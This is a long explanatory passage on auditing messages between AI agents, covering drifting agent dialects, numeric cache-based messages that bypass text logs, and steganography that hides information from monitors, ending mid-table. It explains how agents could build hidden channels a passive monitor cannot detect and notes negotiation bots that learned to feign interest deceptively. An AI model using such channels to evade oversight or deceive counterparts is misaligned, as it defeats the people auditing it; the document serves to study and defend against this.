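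Later work at Facebook showed that the symbols did not necessarily stand for categories such as dogs or cars. Paired agents could agree by relying on low-level visual similarities, without recognizing that a Boston terrier and a Chihuahua are both dogs. They could even agree about patterns of visual noise. Successful coordination is therefore poor evidence that agents' words mean what a human reader would guess.

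Mordatch and Abbeel's agents developed a language closer to human language. They moved around a simulated space with coloured landmarks, and some had goals that only another agent could carry out, such as having that agent go to a particular landmark. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents and combined them into short instructions. But what the words referred to depended on the setting. According to OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents at first invented words for positions such as "top-most", because they shared one map. When the researchers gave each agent its own point of view, the words came to refer to the landmarks' colours.

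*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which one agent saw an object and another had to find out two of its properties by asking questions. Each object had a shape, a colour and a style, with four options for each, which makes 64 possible objects. When the answering agent had 64 symbols, it could give every object its own code, and the pair did well in training without a word for "red" or "square". The agents developed a language with reusable words, which also worked for most new objects, only after the researchers cut the answering agent to four symbols and removed its memory of earlier questions.

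Teaching newcomers is another useful constraint. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans*, each new generation of agents learned from the previous generation's dialogue and then played the same communication game. The agents ended up with a colour-naming system similar to those in human languages. Designers can therefore steer a language towards something people might recognize, but rewarding agents only for completing the task is not enough.

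### The Facebook negotiation bots

The best-known case of drift comes from an experiment that newspapers later exaggerated. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), a paper from Facebook's AI lab, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people. Each pair had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each person had private values for the items. The researchers trained a model to imitate these negotiators, then let it practise against another model to earn more points.

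"Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" reports that when two models practiced negotiating with each other and both learned from it, their language diverged from human language. The models were rewarded only for getting a good deal, so a phrase that confused people wasn't penalized as long as the other model responded well to it, and both models were changing together.

Lewis and colleagues dealt with this by letting only one of the models learn. Its partner, a model that imitated human negotiators, stayed fixed, so the learner had to use language the partner could handle. After every four updates from practice, the learner got one update on the human dialogues.

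These measures prevented most of the drift. Lewis and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose 7% on human-written sentences, from 5.47 before the practice to 5.86 after it. They warn that the rise may partly reflect different choices about what to offer rather than worse language. Readable English did not guarantee honesty, since the models learned to feign interest in an item they did not want so that they could "concede" it later.

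SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) explains that Facebook's researchers simply changed the bots' training and that nobody shut them down in panic. In the popular version of the story, Facebook shut the bots down in fear because they had invented a secret language. The story revived in early 2026, when some news accounts suggested that agents on Moltbook had asked for an encrypted channel. Kahn (2026) compared the two episodes in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*.

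### Emergence World

Drift also happens when nobody is training the models. The AI company Emergence runs Emergence World, a simulated town in which agents hold jobs, vote and use more than 120 tools. Each agent has a record of past events, a diary, and notes on its relationships with other agents (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). The platform logs every line of dialogue, every tool call and every entry in an agent's memory, but auditability requires more than a complete record.

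For its second study, published in September 2026, Emergence placed 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. Each world's agents all ran the same model, except in one world that mixed models. SmarterArticles reports a total of more than 850,000 model calls and close to 50 billion tokens. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

According to SmarterArticles, the share of messages that human reviewers could not follow in the first days reached about 55% for Gemini agents, about 50% for OpenAI's, over 40% for Claude and about 20% for DeepSeek. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents stayed mostly readable. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) put the share at up to half of all messages.

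Several expressions became common enough to count and define.

| Expression | Where it appeared | What the agents meant |
|---|---|---|
| name-first | Claude agents | Putting your own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI agents | A verified absence of any effect, which counts as evidence |
| cold read | The mixed world, 1,472 times | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
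| forge-smith | DeepSeek agents | An agent that builds tools for others |
| the ledger remembers | Mistral agents, more than 5,000 times | Past actions are on record and will count |

Some of the strangest messages become quite clear once a reader knows these meanings. For example, a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the paper had gone through three reviews and improved with each. The Mistral agents used their favourite phrase thousands of times and were still among the easiest to follow, so counting coined expressions is a poor way to measure legibility.

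The ranking of the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Emergence ran each world only once. The agents in a world pick up language from each other, so ten Gemini agents count as one observation of a Gemini town. In the naming game, a single random choice can decide whether a group ends up with "double-box" or "r7", and a second Gemini town might likewise have come out at 30%. The percentages also need a human comparison, because an outsider would fail to follow much of what nurses on a busy ward write to each other, even if the hospital keeps good records.

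Mixing different models may weaken drift, but it does not prevent it. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that agents used less slang where different models took part. But "cold read" still spread through the mixed-model world, and in *KoAGE*, groups that combined four different models formed a shared name in 97% of sessions.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that Emergence has released prompts, agent profiles and logs from the first study, but not the source code that other researchers would need to rerun the towns directly. The paper's researchers asked for the code on 30 October and had received no reply when they finished the paper. They built their own version of the world to study how rules affect agents.

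### Coined names in 2.56 million messages

*Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), written by one of the researchers involved, describes a larger study from December 2026 that followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook. Most names stayed local, but a few spread widely. About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later. A name can evidently catch on even where agents pick up little else from one another.

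Names can also end up in software. In one town where agents used "clean null", one of them built a grading tool with CLEAN_NULL as a result code. An auditor would have to know what the tool counted as a proper test to understand a result, even though the code looks like a value from a FIX dictionary. Agents in the simulated towns built 50 tools that any resident could call by name, and 29 of them each had at least eight users among the ten agents in their town. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent also gave a monitoring system a name that another agent had coined.

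The researchers also ran a guessing game to test whether familiar words would take on new meanings. Groups of ten agents had to refer to six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running Qwen called them "red", "green" and so on, although they had received no information about colour.

In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with 16% for agents from different groups. The researchers had matched objects across groups in whatever way gave the most agreement, so differences in how the groups numbered their objects don't alone explain the gap. Knowing one group's words would have been little help in reading another's, and even within a group the convention was incomplete.

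### Short forms, jargon and familiar words

These results mix together several problems that an auditor should handle separately. The pump order could contain all of them.

| Problem | Example from the pump order | What a reader notices | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | "500 P20 HH 14/5 80rf ok" | Words are missing | Allow longer messages; ask for the full version |
| Jargon | "Packing r7" | A term is unfamiliar | Look it up in a glossary |
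| An ordinary word with a local meaning | "All 80 checked" | Nothing | Compare the word with what the agents did |

Agents often compress their messages because designers penalize long ones. *GlossoGen* (2026) tests this as part of a project led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby and described in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). Groups of agents worked on a shared task over 15 rounds, and each character in a message used up one second. Some groups had 2,000 seconds and others only 150, and some could discuss the results between rounds. Successful groups that had only 150 seconds and could discuss the results went beyond abbreviations to systematic codes. The researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode these without a lot of time and context.

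The obvious remedy is to stop penalizing agents for the extra length that clarity requires. Language models are billed by the token, so a strict limit on message length saves a firm a little money on every message but may make a later investigation harder. If messages must be short, the sender can log a full version at the same time, so that investigators don't have to rely on another model's guess at the meaning a year later.

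Jargon is easier to deal with, because a program can list every term that does not appear in a dictionary or in last month's messages. Each term then only needs a reliable definition. People use jargon too, and a specialist would rather read "clean null" 500 times than read a twelve-word definition each time.

Ordinary words that change meaning are the most dangerous of these problems because the reader has no reason to suspect the change. Suppose the supplier's agents are short of time and start writing "checked" once a pump's serial number is in the database, whether or not anyone has looked at the pump. The buyer's manager reads "80 refurbished, all checked" and approves the order, thinking the message means that someone inspected every pump. Looking up "checked" in a dictionary wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the message would score as normal on an automatic measure of resemblance to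 English, like the one in *GlossoGen*.

### Tests of whether a message matters

An auditor can't study every odd phrase, so it helps to know which messages affect anything. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) provides tests for this. It distinguishes positive signalling, where a message carries information about what its sender saw or will do, from positive listening, where a message changes what the listener does.

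Both tests can use mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

Here p(m, a) is the share of cases in which message m and action a occur together, while p(m) and p(a) are the shares in which m and a each occur. The sum runs over all pairs of messages and actions. Suppose the stock agent sends "r7" half the time and "r2" the other half. If it packs a crate after every "r7" and a carton after every "r2", the message carries one bit of information about the action. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the figure is 0.53 bits. If the agent's packing doesn't depend on the message, the figure is zero.

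Counting how often a listener's actions match the messages it receives does not show whether it uses them. The delivery agent may book a large lorry whenever the stock agent has sent "r7", but only because it reads the packing method in the order file, so its bookings would match the messages even if it ignored them all. To check whether the message affects the booking, a tester has to run the delivery agent again with "r2" in place of "r7" and everything else unchanged. If the booking stays the same over many repetitions, that message had no influence on it.

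Lowe and colleagues found that in some simple games, agents' messages predicted the senders' own actions, but the listeners ignored the messages. Scrambling them made no difference to the results. An observer who saw only that the messages matched the actions could easily have concluded that the agents were communicating. The messages contained information only because each agent used the same part of its network to choose its message and its action.

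The tests can show that "r7" changes which lorry the delivery agent books, which is a good reason to find out what "r7" means, but they don't explain its meaning. They can also show that a strange phrase has no effect on a given action, in which case investigating it can wait. To run the tests, however, a tester needs to rerun the listener. The supplier can do that with its own delivery agent, but the buyer's auditor normally can't.

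### Which remedies work

Developers can tie a model to human text during training. Lewis and colleagues did it with regular updates on human dialogues. A common method today is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = score − β log [ p<sub>agent</sub>(message) / p<sub>human</sub>(message) ]

The fraction is the probability of the message under the agent divided by its probability under a fixed model of human writing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a message is 1,000 times as likely from the agent, the fraction's natural logarithm is about 6.9, and with β at 0.1 the agent loses 0.69 points. The penalty discourages strings such as "80rf ok" but not "all checked", which is common in human writing.

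Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) saw this weakness in an experiment with two translation models. One turned French into English, the other turned the English into German, and the reward depended on the German. A penalty for unnatural wording kept the English fluent, but its meaning still drifted. The meaning drifted less when the English also had to match a picture of the scene. Training could similarly compare the pump agents' messages with the inspection record and penalize "checked" whenever no inspection had taken place.

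Training also has a more basic limit, which is that agents can pick up new expressions after it ends. The agents in Emergence World ran on models that had already been trained, and their shared expressions were stored in their memories and messages. Even a perfectly trained model can pick up "cold hands" from other agents by the third day. An operator could clear the agents' memories regularly, but the agents would also forget useful things about their work, and a term like CLEAN_NULL would remain in the tool.

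An agent trained with a fixed partner has to stay intelligible to that partner, but how much this helps human readers depends on how well the partner represents people. Facebook's negotiator learned to beat its fixed partner, a model trained to imitate humans, by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against real people it averaged only 4.3, less than the imitation model's 4.7, mainly because it closed fewer deals.

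Rotating partners makes it harder for any two agents to build up a private code, since each new partner needs an explanation. But in the naming game, free mixing leads the whole group to one name, which may still be a code like "r7". Rotation therefore replaces many small dialects with one large one. This helps, because one glossary is much easier to maintain than fifty, but it doesn't bring the dialect any closer to English. A firm could also add a few agents that always use the approved terms. In the 2025 experiments that City St George's describes, small committed groups could tip everyone else towards a new name, so an attacker could use the same method to spread a misleading one.

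A glossary works best if agents have to write an entry when they first use a term. The entry should give the date, a definition in ordinary words, an example, and the action that normally follows. Part of this can be automated. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues' system linked each invented word to the English words closest to the picture it named. Commercial terms such as "waived warranty" have no picture, so they will need written definitions. The glossary must also keep old entries, because a term such as "r7" may have had a different meaning in earlier messages.

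Agents can define a term in the glossary and then use it differently, and ordinary words will often have no entry. So the firm also needs to test regularly whether an outsider can predict the agents' actions from their messages. Each month it could draw 100 messages at random from those that led to a recorded action. Someone who does not work with these agents gets each message, the glossary and four possible next actions, and picks the action they think followed. A second person gets the same choices without the message. If the first person is right 85 times and the second 40 times, people can still understand the agents' messages and learn things from them that they could not have guessed from the situation. At two minutes a message, each person needs three hours and twenty minutes.

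With 100 messages, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. A drop to 80% might therefore be chance, but a drop to 65% would need an investigation. The mistakes are often more useful than the score. For "all 80 checked", the outsider would choose "sends the inspection reports", but the log would show that the agent went straight to loading the lorry. Three or four such mistakes about the same word would reveal its local meaning, even if every message containing it looked like good English.

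The test is too easy unless the wrong answers are plausible. The test also misses words that never affect a recorded action. If the supplier keeps no inspection records and always loads the lorry next, outsiders will learn to predict the loading, score well, and still believe that someone looked at the pumps.

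## Messages exchanged as numbers instead of words

A glossary only helps with messages made of words, but agents can also exchange signals that look or sound like noise to a person. Some of these signals are ordinary text in an unusual encoding, and others were never text.

### GibberLink and its decoder

In early 2025, the developers Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov built GibberLink at a hackathon. In their demonstration, one AI voice agent phones a hotel and another answers as the receptionist. They begin in English, establish that both are AI agents, and switch to electronic chirps.

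The chirps came from ggwave, an open-source program that sends data as sound, not from a language the agents invented. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that each agent had a tool that ended the voice call and continued the conversation over ggwave. Each agent was instructed to use the tool once it realized that it was talking to an AI and the other side had confirmed the switch. ElevenLabs, whose voice agents the developers used, says in *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* that its system lets a developer prompt an agent to run custom code in circumstances like these.

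Nobody can follow the chirps by ear, but anyone can recover the text by playing a recording to ggwave's public web demo. The operators could also log each message before ggwave turns it into sound. For an auditor, GibberLink is therefore much like FIX, in that both are easy to read but only with the right tool.

A vector message consists of numbers from inside a neural network. The sender never put the content into words, so there is no original text for a decoder to recover.

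### How one model passes its memory to another

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. At each layer it also computes two more vectors for the token, a key k and a value v, and stores them. When it processes a later token, it computes a query q and combines the stored values:

output = Σ w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>i</sub> = exp(q·k<sub>i</sub>/√d) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(q·k<sub>j</sub>/√d)

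Here d is the length of the key. The better the query matches a token's key, the more that token's value counts. The stored keys and values, called the KV cache, serve as the model's working memory of what it has read so far. If a programmer inserts another agent's keys and values, the sum has more terms, and the receiving model uses them as if they came from material it had processed itself.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass each other numbers instead of words. The first agent reads the question and its instructions. It then takes the vector from its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix, and feeds it back in as if it were the next token, without choosing a word. It can repeat this step up to 80 times. The next agent places the first agent's entire cache in front of its own. Only the last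 agent writes any words.

The agents in LatentMAS are copies of one model, because one model's queries don't fit another model's keys. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models through a trained network called a fuser. Both models read the same question, and the fuser matches up their tokens and layers. It then uses the sender's cache to compute a correction and adds it to the receiver's cache. Each new pair of models needs its own fuser, and in one experiment the fuser had 478 million parameters, compared with the receiver's 596 million.

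Two methods from 2026 reduce these demands. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, point out that Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same text, which agents usually don't. Their adapter is about 4% the size of Cache-to-Cache's and sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. CacheFuse, from *Think Before You Speak* (2026), transfers caches between different models without training.

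Suppose the supplier's stock subagent sends the delivery subagent its cache. The log could record the envelope perfectly, but the content would be a huge block of numbers. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model with 36 layers, stores about 74,000 numbers per token, so 100 tokens of instructions and 40 wordless steps produce more than 10 million numbers. An auditor can use them only with the exact versions of the model and any fuser. If the supplier has deleted those versions, the log is useless to the auditor even if it is intact.

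The 100 tokens of instructions in the cache were text, and anyone with the model can recompute their keys and values, so the log can store the text instead. Passing on a cache of readable text saves time without hiding anything. The main gap in the log is the 40 wordless steps, which have no text to store.

Zou and colleagues estimate how much such steps could hold. If each vector combines d independent features, and each feature can be present, absent or reversed, then expressing m steps in text without loss takes at least

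m × d × log 3 / log V

tokens, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B this comes to 377 tokens per step, or about 15,000 for 40 steps. A model need not use anything like that capacity, but the figure shows why a two-line summary of a vector message deserves some suspicion.

### Large gains in speed, smaller ones in accuracy

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. Their headline gain of 14.6% in accuracy compares a chain of LatentMAS agents with a single model working alone. The average gain over the same chain passing full text was 2.8%. When several specialists reported to a summarizer instead, the average gain over text was 4.6%. LatentMAS also used 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. The results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics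 problems, are fairly typical.

| Setup | Correct | Tokens written | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 81.1% | 1,280 | 449 seconds |
| Four agents, text | 92.3% | 2,324 | 1,739 seconds |
| Four agents, LatentMAS | 93.8% | 860 | 543 seconds |

On the same problems, the smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly better with text. In a further experiment, agents that reasoned in vectors but communicated in text scored only 85.5% on GSM8K. However, they could pass on only the last 128 tokens of what they wrote, so this weak baseline makes text look much worse than it was.

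In the text baseline for Cache-to-Cache, the sender wrote a single message analyzing the question, and the receiver read both the question and the message before answering. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples but did not train the text pair. Their main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The scores below are its averages on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender.

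| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, with extra training | 41.5% |
| Text from the sender | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with a copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with the actual sender | 48.0% |

The fuser scored 5.4 points higher than text and 11 points higher than the untrained receiver. Pairing the receiver with a copy of itself produced 9.5 of those 11 points, so only 1.5 came from pairing it with a different model. A fairer comparison would train the two models that communicate in text on the same examples.

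The speed figures need similar care. Cache-to-Cache was between 1.5 and 14 times as fast as text, depending on the sender. The highest figure came from a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much. From early experiments, Rossi and colleagues report a speed 8.5 times that of text. The CacheFuse figure of up to 12.2 times covers only the wait until the receiver's first token, where skipping a written message helps most.

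Even so, exchanging caches is faster, because the sender doesn't have to write out a message. In one of Fu and colleagues' timings, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing, while the cache exchange took 445. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, and the models in both sets of experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, making them far less capable than those behind today's best agents.

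### Sending the wrong message on purpose

The test of swapping "r7" for "r2" also works on vectors. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave LatentMAS receivers the cache from a different question. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one, but replacing the cache with zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points. The receiver evidently needed a well-formed cache, but its score hardly depended on which question the cache came from.

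The result reversed when only the sender knew the answer. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four made-up facts, each linking one nonsense word to another, and asked the receiver about one of them. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it got 365 right, roughly the number expected from guessing among four options. With the cache from another question, it did worse than guessing because it gave the answer that fitted the wrong cache about 64% of the time.

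Cache-to-Cache failed this test. Its receiver got 345 of 1,500 right with the correct cache and 341 with a wrong one, compared with 1,497 when the facts were in its prompt. This is a harsh test for a method designed for two models that read the same text, and Cheng and colleagues tried only one released version. The result still shows that a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that anything was communicated. Zhang and Emu came to a similar view in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026). On one set of mathematics problems, LatentMAS messages raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem.

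Sending a cache can reveal private information. A LatentMAS cache includes the sender's instructions, and the receiver in Cheng and colleagues' test read made-up private facts from it without a single error. If the buyer's agent sent such a cache to a supplier running the same model, the supplier's agent could probably find out that the buyer would pay up to 40 euros a pump, and the buyer's staff would not see the leak in the log. Fu and colleagues, however, suggest that models could protect private content by sending parts of a cache instead of text.

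### Turning the numbers back into words

Attempts at translation are almost as old as the messages. Baronchelli traces the word "neuralese" to a 2017 paper in which Jacob Andreas and colleagues tentatively proposed it for the vectors that neural agents learned to pass to each other. The paper, *Translating Neuralese*, treated a vector and a sentence as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs. The gap between two sets of beliefs, p and q, can be measured as

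D = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Suppose that after receiving a vector message, the delivery subagent assigns an 80% probability to the pumps being ready on 14 May and 20% to 21 May. The sentence "ready on 14 May" would raise the probability of the earlier date to 95%, a gap of 0.14. "Probably ready on 14 May" would put it at 75%, and is the better translation because the gap is only 0.007. The method suits small games, where researchers can list everything a message might be about, but a message between language models could be about almost anything.

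Anthropic has since trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. One part of the autoencoder converts the numbers that make up this activity into ordinary language, and a second part tries to rebuild the numbers from the text. A text counts as good if the original numbers can be recovered from it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools of this kind are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

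Rebuilding the numbers is a sensible goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate. A text might recover 95% of the variation in a vector and still omit the one detail that matters, such as the 80 refurbished pumps, or include a false detail that the second part has learned to ignore. The text will be fluent either way because a language model writes it. If the translator knows that the agents are discussing a pump order, it can produce "500 pumps, Hamburg, 14 May" from context alone. An auditor would find that plausible but learn nothing about the message.

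LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent writes a normal text reply alongside its vectors, using the same instructions and the same incoming cache. The vectors go to the next agent and the reply goes to the human. Zou and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand. The intermediate text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong.

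They take this as evidence that the text is a reliable probe, but it is weaker than it looks, because a hard question can cause errors in the text and the vectors independently. In one of their examples, a single sentence says that a doll costs the same as three action figures and then, after an "and", gives the price of a red car. An agent's debug text wrongly added the price of the car to the price of the doll, and the final answer contained the same mistake. The vectors may have carried the error to the last agent, but that agent was a copy of the same model reading the same awkward sentence, and could easily have made the mistake by itself.

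### How to test a translation

A good test is to give the stock subagent a random fact that the translator could not guess, such as one of Cheng and colleagues' nonsense facts. The subagent then sends its vector message, and the tester checks whether the translation contains the fact. In other runs, the tester leaves the fact out to see how often the translator reports things that aren't in the message.

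A second test is whether the text affects the receiver the same way the vector does. The tester runs the receiver many times with only the text and compares its behavior with what it does when given the vector. The tester also needs runs with no message, because if the receiver would have done the same thing anyway, any translation would look good. The results for the delivery subagent might look like this.

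| What the delivery subagent receives | Books a large lorry | Books a small lorry | Asks a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector message | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| The text version | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| No message | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The distance between two rows is half the sum of the differences. The vector is 50 points from no message and 2 points from the text, so the text accounts for nearly all of the message's effect on this decision. If the row for "no message" had also been 88%, 7% and 5%, the test would have been uninformative about the translation. Many GSM8K problems would be useless for this test for the same reason.

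The test can still miss an effect for two reasons. A vector might contain an instruction that matters only in rare circumstances, and if 300 runs show no difference, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 1%. The cache also stays in the receiver's memory, so its effect may only appear several steps later. The tester should therefore compare whole tasks, including unusual ones, and not just the next action.

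### Prohibit, confine or require text

The simplest policy is to ban vector messages. Baronchelli quotes a line from Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct that supports a ban: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) makes a milder recommendation, that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor models' written reasoning, and the same advice makes sense for messages.

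Companies would lose little from a ban on numeric messages between agents from different companies, because firms often use different models, many rent them through services that return only text, and neither side wants its instructions to leak. Enforcing the ban takes some attention, because an A2A message can carry a file that contains a cache. But the receiving firm would have to build software to load the cache, so this is unlikely to happen by accident.

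The savings are more attractive inside one company, where the supplier controls both subagents, can keep the model versions, and can rerun any exchange. If the supplier confines vector messages to its own system, the buyer still gets an ordinary text confirmation. But vector messages make it harder to trace responsibility. If the buyer later complains about the 80 refurbished pumps, the supplier may be unable to show whether the stock subagent ever passed information about them to the delivery subagent. An outside investigator would need the supplier's models and cooperation to find out.

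Requiring a text version narrows that gap but loses some of the savings. With Fu and colleagues' timings, if the sender wrote its text alongside the cache exchange, the receiver could still answer after 445 milliseconds, and the text would be ready after about 1,333. The firm would keep the speed but pay for the tokens. A text that arrives a second late is fine for booking a lorry. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as releasing a payment, the system should wait for the text, and then the receiver may as well act on the text alone.

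The supplier could reasonably allow caches of readable text as long as the log keeps the text. Wordless steps should require a text version that has passed both tests, with new tests after every change of model. Wordless steps improve accuracy by an average of 2.8% over full text, so many firms will find that they aren't worth the trouble.

None of these rules covers what happens inside a single model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm in September over a report that the new architecture of OpenAI's Astra could make its reasoning harder to monitor. A firm that bans vector messages between its stock and delivery subagents could still merge the two into one agent, and their exchange would no longer appear in the log.

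## Hidden information in readable messages

Agents that are banned from sending vector messages can still hide information in text. Steganography means hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary. Language drift unintentionally makes messages harder to read, whereas a well-hidden message leaves the visible text just as readable.

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the buyer's purchasing agent so that it uses the wording of a request for 500 pumps to tell the supplier's agent that the buyer would pay 40 euros per pump. The buyer's manager understands every word of the request but finds no mention of the price, and doesn't know why the agent chose those words over others that would have worked just as well.

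### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) gave this situation its standard form. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything in cipher. So they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the story was a way to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to make sure that the other's equipment could not secretly transmit anything else. Similarly, an auditor of AI agents knows what a message is for and wants to rule out any other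 use.

Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish passive wardens, who only read messages, from active wardens, who also change them. An auditor who works from a log is a passive warden.

### Limits on any detector

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin worked out how well a passive warden can do. His definition compares ordinary messages with altered ones:

D(P<sub>C</sub> ‖ P<sub>S</sub>) = Σ P<sub>C</sub>(x) log<sub>2</sub> [ P<sub>C</sub>(x) / P<sub>S</sub>(x) ] ≤ ε

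Here x is a possible message, and the sum runs over all of them. P<sub>C</sub>(x) is the probability that an ordinary sender writes x, and P<sub>S</sub>(x) is the probability that a sender hiding information writes it. D is the relative entropy in bits, the same measure used to compare a vector message with its translation. The hiding method is "ε-secure" if D is at most ε.

A detector flags some messages and passes the rest. If it wrongly flags a share α of ordinary messages and misses a share β of altered ones, then

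α log<sub>2</sub> [ α / (1 − β) ] + (1 − α) log<sub>2</sub> [ (1 − α) / β ] ≤ ε

The left side is the relative entropy between the detector's two flagging rates. It can't exceed ε because no analysis can make two sets of messages easier to tell apart than they already were. With ε at 0.01 bits, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary messages can catch at most 8% of altered ones. If 100 of the day's 25,000 pump orders contained hidden information, it would catch at most about eight of them and raise about 1,245 false alarms. At ε = 0, it would flag both kinds equally often, which is no better than chance. The limit holds for every detector, including a language model far more capable than the sender.

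An auditor can detect hidden information more reliably by testing many messages together, but only if ε is above zero. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so 500 of them at 0.01 bits each come to 5 bits. The formula then allows a detector with the same 5% false alarm rate to catch at most 98% of altered batches. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, reports that an imperfect hider can safely increase the hidden content only in proportion to the square root of the number of messages, so a hundred times as many messages leave room for only ten times as much hidden content. This is a good reason to keep logs for years and test them in bulk.

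### An experiment with a private fact

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a small language model. The model read made-up incident records and told a receiver which of 16 routes each incident should take. Each record also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the receiver did not need. The researchers then changed the sender so that anyone who knew how could extract this fact from its messages. A decoder recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds, while the share of correctly routed incidents fell only from 98.9% to 98.6%.

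A second sender was designed to keep its overall mix of messages the same as an honest sender's. It revealed the fact in 97.7% of rounds. The scores below give the chance that a monitor rates an altered message, or batch of messages, as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the monitor uses | First sender | Second sender |
|---|---|---|
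| Text patterns in one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| The hiding method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The hiding method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The method and the private facts, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the monitor with the private facts caught the second sender. An auditor therefore needs a trusted record of what the sender knew when it wrote each message. The buyer could keep one for its own agent but not for the supplier's. Pandey and colleagues show that a sender and receiver can defeat even this kind of audit if they share a new secret key for every message.

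Their model was small and the task was artificial. But Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that sufficiently capable agents can in general build hidden channels that a passive monitor has practically no way to detect.

### Counting the free choices

A defender who can't detect hidden information can still limit how much of it fits. Once the legitimate content of a message is fixed, the sender can hide something only in the choices that remain:

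hidden bits ≤ H(M | L) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> N

L is the legitimate content, such as 500 pumps at 39 euros, and M is the message that expresses it. H(M | L) is the entropy of M given L, the average uncertainty about the exact message for someone who already knows the content. N is the number of messages that would express that content equally well, and if N is 1, the limit is zero.

Anderson and Petitcolas complain that a limit like this is of little use to someone hiding information, because it doesn't show how much they can hide safely. It is useful to a defender because it holds even if the hiding is perfect. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) proves a matching result for Cachin's case of ε = 0, where the hidden information per message cannot exceed the entropy of ordinary messages. This means people can hide less when ordinary messages are more predictable.

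Suppose a structured pump order leaves the buyer's agent two free choices, a delivery slot and a type of packing, each with eight values that suit the buyer equally well. The agent can choose among 8 × 8 = 64 orders, so its choice could hide log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits. If the agent instead wrote a 200-word note and could pick between two equally good words each time, the note could hide 200 bits. One bit per word is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the subject and on how freely the agent writes.

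| Format | Versions of one order | Most it can hide | In 25,000 orders a day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
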